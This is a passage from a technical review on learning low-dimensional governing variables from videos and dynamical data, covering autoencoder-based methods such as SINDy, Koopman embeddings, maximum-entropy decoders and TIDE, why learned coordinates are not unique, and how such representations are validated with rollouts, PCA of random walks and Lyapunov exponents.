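Any predicted frame has the form D(v) for some code v. By the second assumption, v = E(X) for a real frame X. The predicted frame is therefore D(E(X)), the one-step prediction from X. By the first assumption, it lies within ε of a real frame, however long the rollout.

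The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. Chen and colleagues support it by noting that the latent space has no more dimensions than the set of states, so a prediction has no extra direction in which to leave the set. But a prediction can also leave the set within those dimensions. If an encoder arranges a pendulum's states as a flat ring, for example, the hole in the middle lies in the same plane and corresponds to no real state. The conclusion also covers only whether a frame looks possible, not whether it is the right frame for that moment, so a rollout could show a sharp pendulum in the wrong place at every step and still satisfy it.

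The narrow code's one-step predictions are less accurate than the wide network's, because the second compression loses some detail. Chen and colleagues therefore use a hybrid scheme. They take N steps with the wide latent vectors, then one step through the neural state variables to bring the prediction back towards a possible frame, and repeat. On the rigid double pendulum, values of N from 3 to 6 worked about equally well.

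The narrow code also helped when the starting frames were damaged. Chen and colleagues covered part of the pendulum or the background with a coloured square, or added random noise to the pixels, changes the networks had not seen in training. With the widest latent vector, the predicted picture could become blurred or empty after a single step. The 64-entry version sometimes recovered after several bad steps. Rollouts through the neural state variables were the most robust for every type and strength of damage.

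### Why pixel error misleads

Scoring a long video prediction by comparing it with the real video pixel by pixel can favour frames with no pendulum.

Suppose an arm covers 100 pixels, each of which differs from the plain background by 1. A blank prediction is wrong at those 100 pixels, so its total squared error is 100. A sharp prediction that puts the arm slightly to one side, so that it doesn't overlap the real one, is wrong at the 100 pixels where the arm is and the 100 where it was predicted, so its error is 200. If the predicted arm overlaps the real one on a fraction q of its area, the error is 200(1 − q), so the sharp prediction has a lower error than the blank one only when more than half of the arm overlaps.

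Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their rollouts. After the predicted images had faded to plain background, the pixel error stayed roughly constant and was lower than the error of clear predictions that were slightly off. The way pixel error is calculated may also help explain why the images fade. When the arm's position is uncertain, a network trained on squared error minimizes its average error by blending images of the possible positions, which produces a blur.

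The reject ratio avoids this problem, but it requires knowing which physical quantities to look for. For a lava lamp, nobody can say what these are. Chen and colleagues therefore train another small network, F, to predict the next neural state variables from the present ones. They then compare two consecutive predicted frames, X̂(t) and X̂(t+1), by computing

‖E(X̂(t+1)) − F(E(X̂(t)))‖

This measure is the distance between the state encoded from the second frame and the state F predicts from the first. A frozen picture of a pendulum in mid-swing passes the reject test but should score badly on this measure, because F predicts movement. On the double pendulums, where both measures are available, it correlated strongly with the reject ratio. But it shares an encoder with some of the rollouts it evaluates, so it is not an independent check on them.

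### What the variables contain

To test whether the neural state variables hold familiar physical quantities, Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer network to calculate angles, velocities and energies from them, using known values for 30% of the data. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of principal components of the wider latent vectors. The average errors follow, with one value for each arm of the double pendulum.

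| Input to the readout network | Single pendulum, angle (degrees) | Single pendulum, angular velocity (degrees/s) | Rigid double pendulum, angles (degrees) | Rigid double pendulum, angular velocities (degrees/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural state variables | 6.15 | 43.45 | 10.32, 10.17 | 88.01, 126.88 |
| PCA of 8,192 latent variables | 19.99 | 134.68 | 29.23, 45.74 | 163.67, 380.42 |
| PCA of 64 latent variables | 63.23 | 252.00 | 16.87, 16.89 | 196.52, 322.27 |

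The neural state variables did better in every column, and the results for the elastic pendulum's angles and velocities were similar. If all angles were equally likely, a blind guess would be wrong by 90 degrees on average, so an error of 6 degrees means the variables contain most of the information about the angle. PCA was at a disadvantage because two or four components rarely span a curved set of states. The comparison shows that a nonlinear code of this size is much better than a linear one, but not how close it is to the best possible code. The first network's predicted frames gave the single pendulum's angle to within 0.22 degrees, which suggests that the second compression lost detail or that the readout network failed to extract it.

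Chen and colleagues say that their method needs no prior knowledge of the physics. They used the known angles and velocities only to evaluate the variables. But someone studying an unfamiliar system lacks these values and so cannot run the test that links the variables to physical quantities. Some prior knowledge also went into the method. Besides the even-number rule, the use of two frames assumes that positions and velocities, as seen by the camera, are enough to determine what happens next. A system whose behavior depends on more of its past, or that has a relevant part out of view, would need a different input.

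### Smooth variables and a learned vector field

Another drawback of the original neural state variables is that they can jump suddenly while a pendulum swings smoothly. One possible cause is the gap that an encoder can leave in a circle, since any trajectory that crosses the gap appears to leap. The reconstruction loss does not penalize these jumps if the decoder can undo them. But variables that jump have no useful rate of change, so they cannot be used in a differential equation.

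*Continuity-Preserving Convolutional Autoencoders for Learning Continuous Latent Dynamical Models from Images* (2025) identifies the same problem and addresses it through the design of the encoder. Huang and colleagues instead add two terms to the loss of the second autoencoder. The first penalises large steps between nearby states:

max(0, ‖V(t+2Δt) − V(t)‖ − 2L₀)

Here V is the vector of state variables, Δt is the time between frames, and L₀ is the step size allowed without penalty, which they set to 0.05. In some cases they also penalise steps between adjacent frames. On its own, the first term has the trivial solution of squeezing all states towards one point. The second term prevents this by rewarding states that spread evenly through the latent space. During training, the weight of both terms repeatedly rises from zero, stays high for a while and drops back, which improves the reconstruction.

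Huang and colleagues then train a network F̂ to give the rate of change at every point:

dV/dt = F̂(V)

A vector field assigns each state an arrow showing where the system goes next and how fast. During training, the researchers follow the arrows from a starting state and compare the resulting path with the encoded video. Before training, they remove the sequences with the largest jumps, so the final data is smooth partly because of selection.

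They tested the method on a mass on a spring, a single pendulum, the filmed double pendulum and flow past a cylinder. For the single pendulum, the fastest change in the latent state, relative to the variables' range, fell from 42.8 to 7.4. Long predictions were also more accurate than the earlier scheme's rollouts and about as stable.

The vector field also lets researchers analyse a system as they would with an equation. To find resting states, Huang and colleagues solved F̂(V) = 0 and decoded the solutions into pictures. For the three mechanical systems, the pictures correctly showed the mass at its central position or the arms hanging straight down, even though these states need not appear in the training videos. To test stability, they started trajectories near these states and checked that the trajectories stayed close for 300 time steps, five times the length of the training sequences.

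The natural frequencies of small oscillations provide a stricter test. Near a resting state V₀, the dynamics are approximately linear:

dV/dt = J(V − V₀)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F̂, and the frequencies follow from its eigenvalues. These do not depend on which state variables the autoencoder happened to find. A smooth, invertible change of variables acts near V₀ like multiplication by an invertible matrix P, which turns J into PJP⁻¹, and this has the same eigenvalues. One can therefore compare the frequencies with theory without first translating the variables into angles and velocities.

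For the single pendulum, Huang and colleagues estimated a natural frequency of 5.16 radians per second, averaged over three training runs, where theory gives 5.43. For the filmed double pendulum, which has two natural frequencies, the estimates were 6.88 and 16.15, against 6.40 and 14.01 for an idealised pendulum without friction. The largest relative error, 19%, was for the simplest system, the mass on a spring, with an estimate of 10.63 against a true value of 8.94. So the learned field has roughly the right shape near rest, but its derivatives are not precise.

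Further from rest, the learned trajectories were qualitatively correct. The mass on a spring took the same time for every oscillation, while the single pendulum took longer for wider swings. For the double pendulum, Huang and colleagues divided the latent space into boxes and measured how quickly 100 long trajectories entered new ones. This separated regular motion, which stayed in a small region, from apparently chaotic motion, which spread widely. Nearby starting states also moved apart faster in the apparently chaotic motion. The same procedure with the older, jumpy variables missed some chaotic cases.

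In the fluid flow, the latent state settled at a point when the flow was slow. At higher speeds it first approached a point and then began to circle, which corresponds to the regular shedding of vortices behind the cylinder. A count of three variables agrees with earlier mathematical analyses of this flow. But each video had its own fixed flow speed, which affects how the flow develops, so the three variables may partly encode that speed as well as the flow's changing state. This would also fit the method's finding of a different resting state for each slow flow.

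Huang and colleagues also changed the learned system by adding the term −γ(V − V₀), where γ sets the strength of the damping. This term draws every trajectory towards rest, and the decoded videos showed pendulums gradually coming to a stop, a behaviour absent from the simulated training data. With the older variables, even unmodified trajectories often produced implausible images.

Huang and colleagues had to tune the weights of the two additional loss terms by hand for each system, and sometimes for each training run. The weight on smoothness ranged from 16 for the double pendulum to 1,024 for the fluid. They also assume that small errors in the learned equations do not change the long-term behaviour and that the videos cover enough of the state space. They therefore describe their findings about long-term behaviour as suggestive until someone confirms them by analysis. They leave systems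 with sudden changes, such as collisions, to future work.

### Distractions and explicit equations

Lipson, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, has since worked on videos with moving backgrounds and partly hidden objects. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses attention over the whole video, instead of purely local filters, to focus on the parts that matter for the dynamics. It then selects the most physically meaningful latent variables by linear correlation, and trains its dynamics model to pull nearby trajectories together so that errors shrink during a rollout. The selection step requires a known quantity to correlate with, which may not be available for an unfamiliar system. Pulling trajectories together suits a damped pendulum, where they do converge, but in a chaotic pendulum they move apart, so a strong pull would stabilise the prediction by distorting the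 dynamics.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, derive explicit equations from video by repeatedly proposing and refining candidates, looking for the most concise ones that fit the motion. They report accurate equations for both simulated and real videos, with long-term predictions that stay stable where those of other methods quickly diverge. An equation is easier to inspect than a neural network's vector field, though its symbols still need a physical interpretation.

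## When a learned coordinate counts as a governing variable

There is a simple argument for treating the output of a compressing autoencoder as the governing variables of a system:

1. The latent variables predict the future, so they contain the state.
2. There are as few of them as possible, so none is redundant.
3. Therefore they are the governing variables.

The prediction in the first premise must use only the latent variables, so their dynamics must be closed, meaning that the next latent state depends only on the present latent state and any outside input. A pendulum's angle alone does not have this property. If the data contain the full state and the decoder reconstructs the data exactly, the latent dynamics are always closed, because decoding z, applying the true rule F and encoding the result gives the latent rule G(z) = E(F(D(z))).

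To count as governing variables, the latent variables must be closed and also contain enough information to reconstruct the observations. For example, the energy of a frictionless pendulum is closed because it never changes, but you can't determine the arm's position from its energy alone.

Suppose that a set of latent variables z meets all these conditions. Now apply any invertible function P to it and call the result w = P(z). The new variables follow the rule

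w(t+1) = P(G(P⁻¹(w(t))))

so they are closed too. The decoder can undo P, so the predictions are identical, and there are as many variables as before. Both premises are true of w whenever they are true of z. There are infinitely many choices of P, so the conclusion does not follow.

### Two cups of coffee

Let x and y be the temperatures of two cups of coffee, measured from room temperature. The cups stand in separate rooms, and the second has thinner walls and cools three times as fast:

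x′ = −x

y′ = −3y

The prime marks a rate of change, here per hour. The same cups can be described by the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives u′ = −x − 3y and v′ = −x + 3y. Since x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2, these become

u′ = −2u + v

v′ = u − 2v

Each variable now appears in the other's equation. Someone who got u and v from an autoencoder might conclude that two quantities influence each other, even though the cups are in different rooms.

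Under a natural definition, one variable acts on another if the second variable's rate of change has a nonzero partial derivative with respect to the first. For the original temperatures, ∂x′/∂y = 0 and ∂y′/∂x = 0. For the sum and difference, ∂u′/∂v = 1 and ∂v′/∂u = 1. So whether two variables interact depends on the coordinates, because a partial derivative holds the other variable fixed. Raising v while u stays fixed means warming the first cup and cooling the second by the same amount, which changes the total rate of cooling because the second cup loses heat faster.

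The equations cannot even show which situation is the real one. They can also be written as

u′ = −u + (v − u)

v′ = −v + (u − v)

which describes two identical cups that touch, where u and v are their temperatures. Each cup loses heat to the room and exchanges heat with the other. In that case u and v are the natural variables and the interaction is physical, while the average and the difference of the temperatures evolve separately.

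Any linear system with a full set of eigenvectors separates in this way. Prokop and Gelens describe the general procedure, which is to write the rule as a matrix and use its eigenvectors as axes. Each new coordinate then evolves on its own. Some nonlinear systems also separate. With suitable units, a frictionless pendulum obeys θ′ = ω and ω′ = −sin θ, so its angle θ and angular velocity ω interact. But its swing can also be described by two variables that do not interact. One is its energy, which stays constant. The other is the time since it last passed the lowest point moving to the right, which increases at a rate of one until it resets.

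Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves other properties, including the number of variables, the resting states and their stability, the closed loops, and the eigenvalues near a resting state, like those behind the pendulums' natural frequencies. For u and v, these eigenvalues are −1 and −3, the cooling rates of the separate cups. Statements about these properties don't require a preferred set of coordinates, but a statement that one latent variable drives another does.

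### Few terms in the equations

Narrowing the choice requires an assumption about the coordinates beyond how well they predict and how many there are. One option is to prefer the coordinates with the simplest equations, which here are the separate temperatures. Their two equations have one term each, while the equations for the sum and difference have four terms in total.

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) looks for such equations in recorded variables. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, such as 1, z₁, z₂, z₁² and z₁z₂, and a regression fits the rates of change with as few of them as possible. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, combined this regression with an autoencoder, so that the coordinates and the equations are learned together. If x is again a data point, z = E(x) its code, Θ(z) the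 library and Ξ the table of coefficients, the loss is

‖x − D(z)‖² + λ₁‖x′ − ∇D(z)·Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖∇E(x)·x′ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The λ₂ term measures the mismatch between the equation's prediction, Θ(z)Ξ, and the code's rate of change, ∇E(x)·x′, which the chain rule gives from the data's measured rate of change, x′. The network could make this error small by shrinking the code towards zero. The λ₁ term discourages this by converting the equation's prediction back into the units of the data before comparing it with x′. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients and so favours small ones. At fixed intervals during training, Champion and colleagues also set every coefficient below a threshold to zero.

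Their hardest test started from the Lorenz system:

z₁′ = σ(z₂ − z₁)

z₂′ = z₁(ρ − z₃) − z₂

z₃′ = z₁z₂ − βz₃

They mixed the three variables and their cubes into 128 measured quantities. The method used these to find a model with three variables and seven terms. Simulations of this model stayed within 1% of the true trajectory for as long as the training trajectories lasted, then drifted away, as expected in a chaotic system.

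However, the equations did not look like Lorenz's until Champion and colleagues made a further change of variables, which recovered the familiar form up to an arbitrary scaling. The original system also has seven terms when multiplied out, so neither form could have been preferred for having fewer terms. Similarly, measuring z₃ from ρ instead of from zero removes the term ρz₁ from the second equation and adds a constant to the third, so the total stays at seven. Champion and colleagues could rely on already knowing Lorenz's equations to choose the final change of variables.

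They also generated a video of a pendulum, which showed the weight as a blurred spot, and trained the model on it with one latent variable, z, and an equation for the acceleration of z. Five of ten training runs found the correct equation, z″ = −sin z. A researcher studying an unfamiliar system would have no known equation to check against and would need another way to tell which runs were correct.

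Whether an equation has few terms also depends on the library and the units. An equation that needs only a few sine terms can need many polynomial terms, and Prokop and Gelens warn that sparse regression can give uninterpretable results when the library is poorly suited to the data. If z′ = az² and one switches to units that make every value of z ten times larger, the coefficient falls to a/10 and may drop below the threshold.

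Finally, the method needs rates of change, which are hard to estimate from noisy data. Champion and colleagues say it requires nearly noise-free measurements. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a denoising step to the same architecture.

When a field suggests a form for the equations, researchers can impose it. Grassi, Nauman and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the complexity of chemical networks via interpretable autoencoders*, required the latent variables to behave like substances in a chemical reaction network. They reduced an astrochemical network of 29 substances and 224 reactions to 5 latent substances and 12 reactions, which made the computation 65 times faster. The smaller network is easy to read, but its arrows represent interactions between learned coordinates and need not correspond to reactions between real substances.

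### Linear latent dynamics

Another option is to prefer coordinates in which the dynamics are linear. The theory behind this dates from 1931, when Bernard Koopman described a system by how functions of its state change, instead of how the state itself changes. Let g be any measurement of the state, such as the height of a pendulum's weight. The Koopman operator K turns g into the function that gives the value of the same measurement one step later:

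(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

This operator is linear even when F is not, because K applied to a sum of two measurements is the sum of K applied to each. The disadvantage is that it acts on the space of all such functions, which has infinitely many dimensions. The useful functions are its eigenfunctions, which are only multiplied by a constant at each step:

φ(F(x)) = λφ(x)

A few eigenfunctions that together determine the state would provide coordinates whose dynamics are linear and closed. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which researchers also apply to transformers, approximates the operator using only the recorded quantities themselves, so it can miss eigenfunctions that are nonlinear functions of those quantities.

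Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained an autoencoder to find eigenfunctions. Their loss penalises three errors, with K now standing for a small matrix and m for a number of steps:

- ‖x(t) − D(E(x(t)))‖, the reconstruction error
- ‖E(x(t+m)) − KᵐE(x(t))‖, the departure from linear dynamics in the latent space
- ‖x(t+m) − D(KᵐE(x(t)))‖, the error in predicting the data

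They also penalise large weights. The simplest test was a system with two variables:

x₁′ = −0.05x₁

x₂′ = −(x₂ − x₁²)

The system's trajectories quickly approach a curve close to the parabola x₂ = x₁² and then move slowly along it. Setting φ = x₂ − (10/9)x₁² gives φ′ = −x₂ + x₁² + (1/9)x₁² = −φ, so x₁ and φ both obey linear equations and the system can be solved exactly by hand. The autoencoder also found coordinates that flattened the curve, and it recovered the correct eigenvalues.

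The pendulum is harder because wide swings take longer than narrow ones, while a fixed 2 × 2 matrix produces only a single frequency. Representing the whole range of frequencies with a fixed matrix would take many more latent variables. Lusch and colleagues instead added a second network that calculates the frequency from the distance to the centre of the latent space. The swings then became nearly perfect circles in two latent variables. Predictions remained quite accurate but deteriorated sooner at higher energies. This approach weakens the assumption of linearity, because the rule is linear only for swings of a given size. They also applied it to a simplified model of flow past a cylinder, where they let the damping vary with distance from the centre too.

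Requiring linear equations is not enough to separate the coffee cups, since u and v also obey linear equations. Lusch and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making the matrix block-diagonal, with one block for each real eigenvalue or complex pair, so that variables in different blocks cannot interact.

But even linear equations without interactions do not determine the coordinates. Let w = y + cx³ for any constant c. Then

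w′ = −3y + 3cx²·(−x) = −3(y + cx³) = −3w

so x and w obey the same two equations as x and y, with the same number of terms. One can recover y from x and w, so this is another invertible re-mixing. It works because x³ decays exactly as fast as y. For other cooling rates, a suitable power of |x| has the same effect.

### Maximum entropy

Another way to reduce the freedom is to fix the form of the decoder. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (Chung, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Edwin. It applies to data that are positive and sum to one at each time, such as the shares of particles in clusters of different sizes.

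Suppose one knows only the averages of a few quantities Yₖ over a distribution. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution that has these averages and is otherwise as spread out as possible. The solution has the form

q(i,t) = exp(−Σₖ Zₖ(t)Yₖ(i)) / Ω(t)

where i labels the category, t is the time, and Ω makes the shares add up to one. The latent variables are the multipliers Zₖ. In ordinary uses of the principle the researcher chooses the quantities Yₖ, but Edwin learns them as well. Its loss is

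Σ p log(p/q) + λ_Z[½‖Z′ − Θ(Z)Ξ_Z‖² + ν_Z²‖Ξ_Z‖₀] + λ_Y[½‖Y − Θ(s)Ξ_Y‖² + ν_Y²‖Ξ_Y‖₀]

The first term measures how far the compressed distribution q is from the data p. The first bracket favors a short equation of motion for Z, much as SINDy does, and ‖Ξ‖₀ counts its terms. The second bracket favors a short formula for Y in terms of known properties s of the categories, such as position or cluster size. This formula gives each latent variable a meaning. For example, if Y is the squared position, the distribution is a bell curve and Z is proportional to one over its variance.

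One test simulated 70 particles that stick together, a process described by 70 coupled equations, one for each possible cluster size. Edwin reduced them to a single equation, Z′ = −aZ² with a positive constant a, and found that Y is proportional to the cluster size k. After rescaling Z, the share of clusters of size k is therefore proportional to e^(−Zk). When Z is small, 1/Z is roughly the average cluster size.

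Even this one-variable model could be written in terms of r = 1/Z instead. Then r′ = −Z′/Z² = a, so r grows at a constant rate. The equations for Z and r both have one term. The reason to prefer Z is the decoder's exponential form, in which Z multiplies a property of the clusters.

With several latent variables, some freedom remains because the exponent contains only products of Z and Y. Multiplying Z by an invertible matrix and Y by the matching inverse therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. This is still far less freedom than an ordinary autoencoder has, and the short formulas for Z′ and Y reduce it further. In simulations of recurrent networks with 100 neurons, Chung and colleagues found that Edwin's latent variables closely tracked the known collective variables, but only after a linear alignment.

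The comparison with the SINDy autoencoder shows that a more restricted decoder can help. Both methods reconstructed the data accurately, but across ten random starting points, Edwin's equations were highly consistent, while the SINDy autoencoder's trajectories and equations differed qualitatively from run to run. Given a short stretch of new data under changed conditions, Edwin's forecasts typically had less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

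The tests favor Edwin, though. In two, the true distributions are bell curves, which its decoder can represent exactly. In three, each model trained on a single trajectory, which puts networks with many weights at a disadvantage. Chung and colleagues also kept the SINDy autoencoder's original settings for the reconstruction test, although they tuned the autoencoders before the forecasting test.

They also applied Edwin to microscope recordings of clusters of RNA and fat particles, where nobody knows the true equations. The data were the shares of 12 cluster sizes at 28 times, one minute apart. One latent variable was enough to describe them. The share of size k was roughly proportional to k^(−Z), and Z relaxed from about 2.75 towards 1.41. Diluting the fat particles slowed this relaxation and adding RNA sped it up, but the final value stayed about the same. This difference between the speed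 and the final value is some reason to think that the coordinate separates two real features of the process, though the evidence comes from only three recordings for each changed condition.

### Smoothness and human intuition

In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) look for variables that resemble those a physicist would choose, without giving the network any examples of them. They assume that such variables represent the system accurately, obey simple equations and change smoothly over time. Their method, TIDE, uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent variable instead of a single value. The loss is

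−L_ELBO − L_dyn + λ₂L_reg

L_ELBO rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that are far from a standard distribution. L_dyn rewards a small network for predicting the next latent state, and hence the next frames. L_reg adds up the sizes of the first four differences between successive latent states, with weights of 5, 25, 125 and 625. TIDE first rescales each latent variable to a fixed range, so that L_reg can't be reduced simply by shrinking them all.

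Zhang and colleagues tested TIDE on the nine videos from which the earlier work had extracted neural state variables. For the single pendulum, the smoothness penalty was 1.13, compared with 177.78 for the older variables. This is mostly a check that training worked, since the loss contains the same penalty. A more informative test searched for formulas that express the latent variables through the known angle and velocity. The mean squared error of the best formulas was 0.006 for TIDE and 0.34 for the older variables. But the formula for one of TIDE's variables was

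(0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

This variable depends smoothly on the angle θ, but no physicist would choose it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one set of variables reduces uncertainty about another. TIDE scored 0.68 on the single pendulum and the older method scored 0.48, but on the two double pendulums their scores differed by less than the margin of error. In principle, invertibly re-mixing a whole set of variables doesn't change its mutual information with another set, so mutual information is a poor measure of whether the coordinates are natural. A difference in scores may instead reflect lost information, or jumps that the estimate smooths over.

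Smoothness rules out variables that jump, but sums and differences of smooth variables are also smooth. Smoothness would therefore give TIDE little basis for selecting the coffee temperatures over their sum and difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that state variables are not unique, and leave open which conditions on the data would make them unique.

### What data alone cannot decide

The same problem arises in machine learning research on disentanglement, which tries to make each latent variable correspond to one independent factor behind the data, such as the shape or the lighting in a picture. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that disentanglement is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data.

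In the simplest case, two independent factors have standard normal distributions. Their joint distribution is the same after any rotation, so the rotated factors are also independent and standard normal, although each now mixes both of the originals. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same data. The two models therefore fit equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The argument extends to other continuous distributions because one can transform each factor separately into a normal one, rotate the results together, and transform back.

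This proof treats the data as separate snapshots. Their order in time can break the tie. Suppose that each factor is correlated with its own value one step later, by ρ₁ for the first and ρ₂ for the second, and that the factors remain independent of each other. After a rotation by an angle α, the covariance between one mixed variable now and the other one step later is

(ρ₁ − ρ₂) sin α cos α

If the correlations differ, this is zero only when α is a multiple of 90°, and such a rotation can only swap the factors or reverse their signs. So requiring the variables to be independent across time as well recovers the original factors. If ρ₁ = ρ₂, the ambiguity remains. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Morioka proved a version of this result for nonlinear mixtures, under conditions on how each factor depends on its own past.

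Independence also resolves the ambiguity that linear dynamics left for the coffee cups. If the two starting temperatures are independent across trials, then x and y are independent but x and w = y + cx³ are not. This works only if the temperatures are independent, which they would not be if the cups were touching.

Interventions can identify the right coordinates without it. Suppose someone can heat either cup alone, by any amount and from any starting temperatures, and looks for two coordinates such that each kind of intervention changes only one of them. The coordinate that stays fixed when x changes cannot depend on x, and the one that stays fixed when y changes cannot depend on y. One coordinate must therefore be a function of x alone and the other a function of y alone, so the only remaining choice is the scale on which to measure each temperature. The sum and difference fail because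 heating one cup changes both.

Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, likewise distinguish accurate prediction from understanding, which they say requires knowledge of causes and lets one foresee the effects of interventions. It is hard to know whether an intervention changes only one governing variable. An experimenter can set any activation in an artificial neural network to any value, which is far more control than anyone has over a brain or a chemical reaction. But changing a single unit does not necessarily change a single governing variable, and an experimenter who knew which combination of units would do so would already know the variable.

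### A working definition

A set of learned coordinates can reasonably count as governing variables if it meets three conditions:

- **Closed dynamics.** The next latent state depends only on the present one and the input, and the latent variables suffice to rebuild the observations.
- **Minimal number.** No smaller set does the same, apart from any extra variables that a continuous code needs to represent a closed shape such as a circle.
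- **A stated reason for these coordinates.** The researcher says why they are preferable to their re-mixings, and which re-mixings the reason leaves open.

The reason can be a short equation, a link to a measurable quantity, or an intervention that changes one coordinate and leaves the others alone. The neural state variables from the pendulum videos nearly meet the first two conditions but lack such a reason. We can therefore use them to count variables and make predictions, but not to claim that one of them acts on another.

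## How a low-dimensional representation is validated

Researchers don't know the true state variables of an unfamiliar network, so they have to use tests to judge a learned set of latent variables. They can find out which wrong models pass a test by trying it on a simulated system whose state variables they chose. Most such studies come from neuroscience, where a model typically receives only the electrical impulses of simulated neurons and has to infer the underlying state.

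### Reconstruction on held-out data

The simplest test is to train an autoencoder on part of the data and measure its reconstruction error on the rest. A high error can mean that the model has too few latent variables, sometimes that it has too many, or that it has memorised its training examples. In *Measuring amount of computation done by C.elegans using whole brain neural activity*, Li, Leifer and Wolpert (2025) fitted models of different sizes to the Lorenz system. When the system's parameters produced a regular cycle, which needs only two variables, the error fell and then rose as they added latent variables, because the larger models overfitted. In the chaotic case, which needs three, larger models continued to help.

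An ordinary autoencoder processes each moment separately, so shuffling the moments would destroy the dynamics without changing its error. Li, Leifer and Wolpert encountered this limit with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Their autoencoder generally reconstructed the patterns more accurately than PCA, but its error did not separate automata that produce random-looking patterns from those in which localised structures interact. A model with its own latent dynamics did separate them.

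### Why a random walk looks low-dimensional

With PCA, reconstruction quality is usually given as the share of the variance that the first few components explain. A high share does not prove that the system has only a few important variables. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that two components can explain three quarters of the variance in a high-dimensional random walk, whose steps are pure noise.

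They consider a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step:

x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

The walk has n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions, so the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. Along component k, the position over time is then a cosine, cos(πkt/n), and the variance is proportional to

1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

Slow cosines have the largest variance because a walk strays furthest over long times. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k explains a share of

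6/(π²k²)

The first two components explain 76% of the variance (61% and 15%). Twelve explain about 95%, even though the walk takes every step in a new direction. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the shares closely matched the formula.

A plot of the second component against the first can also be misleading, because the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 makes it a parabola, which looks like an orderly trajectory.

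The Levina-Bickel estimator would not detect the random walk either. Positions s steps apart are separated by a distance of about √s, so the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r², as it does on a surface. With 20 neighbours, the estimated dimension is about 2.3.

The same pattern appears in real networks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image network, as it trained. The variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift, which adds variance to the first component. When a pull towards a central point confines a walk, the variance eventually spreads more evenly over the components.

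A fair comparison needs a random walk with the same number of steps, drift and step sizes as the data. This matching matters most when a trajectory has few steps and many dimensions, such as one token's path through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

Another check is to fit the components to one trajectory and measure how much of the variance of a different trajectory they explain. If the trajectories share a low-dimensional structure, the explained variance should stay high. By comparison, two components fitted to one random walk in 10,000 dimensions explain on average 0.02% of the variance of an independent walk, if steps in all directions are equally likely.

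### Rollouts

A rollout tests whether the latent dynamics are closed, because the encoder supplies only the starting state and the latent rule must produce all the later ones. For videos, pixel error is a poor measure of a rollout because it can favour a blank picture.

A rollout can succeed for the wrong reason if the encoder sees the future. Many models of brain activity encode an entire recording into a starting state and then try to reproduce the recording from it. Suppose the recording consists of ten values, y(1) to y(10), and the model has ten latent variables. The encoder could store the values as a list:

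z = (y(1), y(2), …, y(10))

At each step, the latent rule shifts the list of future values one place to the left, and the decoder reads out the first entry. The rollout is perfect and the latent dynamics are closed, but the rule would be the same for any system. An encoder that sees only the past cannot copy future values into the list.

In a chaotic system, the opposite problem occurs: even the correct model eventually fails. If two states start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, their distance grows on average as

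δ(t) ≈ δ(0)e^(λt)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ means that nearby trajectories separate, and a negative λ means that they converge. For the Lorenz system with its usual parameters, λ is about 1 per unit of time. An error of one millionth in the starting state therefore grows to order one in about 14 time units, since ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. After that, a perfect model's prediction is no longer close to the true trajectory.

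### Long-run behaviour

The model should still behave like the system in the long run. A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, which give the average rates at which small disturbances grow or decay in different directions. The model should reproduce these exponents and the system's fixed points, or resting states.

As with the learned pendulum models, eigenvalues describe the motion near a fixed point. If time advances in steps, the state approaches the point along directions whose eigenvalues have size less than one and moves away along directions whose eigenvalues have size greater than one. Complex eigenvalues mean that the state rotates. Neither these eigenvalues nor the Lyapunov exponents depend on the choice of latent coordinates.

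This test rejects models that follow the data for a while but then settle into a state the real system never reaches. It needs to compare the full list of Lyapunov exponents, because the largest one alone can miss an extra variable. For example, adding a fourth variable with the equation z₄′ = −z₄ to the Lorenz system would leave the largest exponent and the shape of the attractor unchanged, but it would add an exponent to the list. The test also requires the true fixed points and exponents, or enough data to estimate them.

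### Simulated neurons with a known state

Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, examined whether models that reproduce neural activity also recover the underlying state. They began with the Arneodo system, which is mildly chaotic and has three variables. They mixed the variables into the firing rates of 10 simulated neurons and drew random impulses at these rates. This produced 1,600 segments of 70 time steps each, and they used 1,280 of them for training.

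In each model, an encoder read a segment and supplied a starting state, a latent rule produced the later states, and a decoder converted these into firing rates. Some models used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, as the latent rule. Others used a neural differential equation, in which a separate network calculates the latent state's rate of change.

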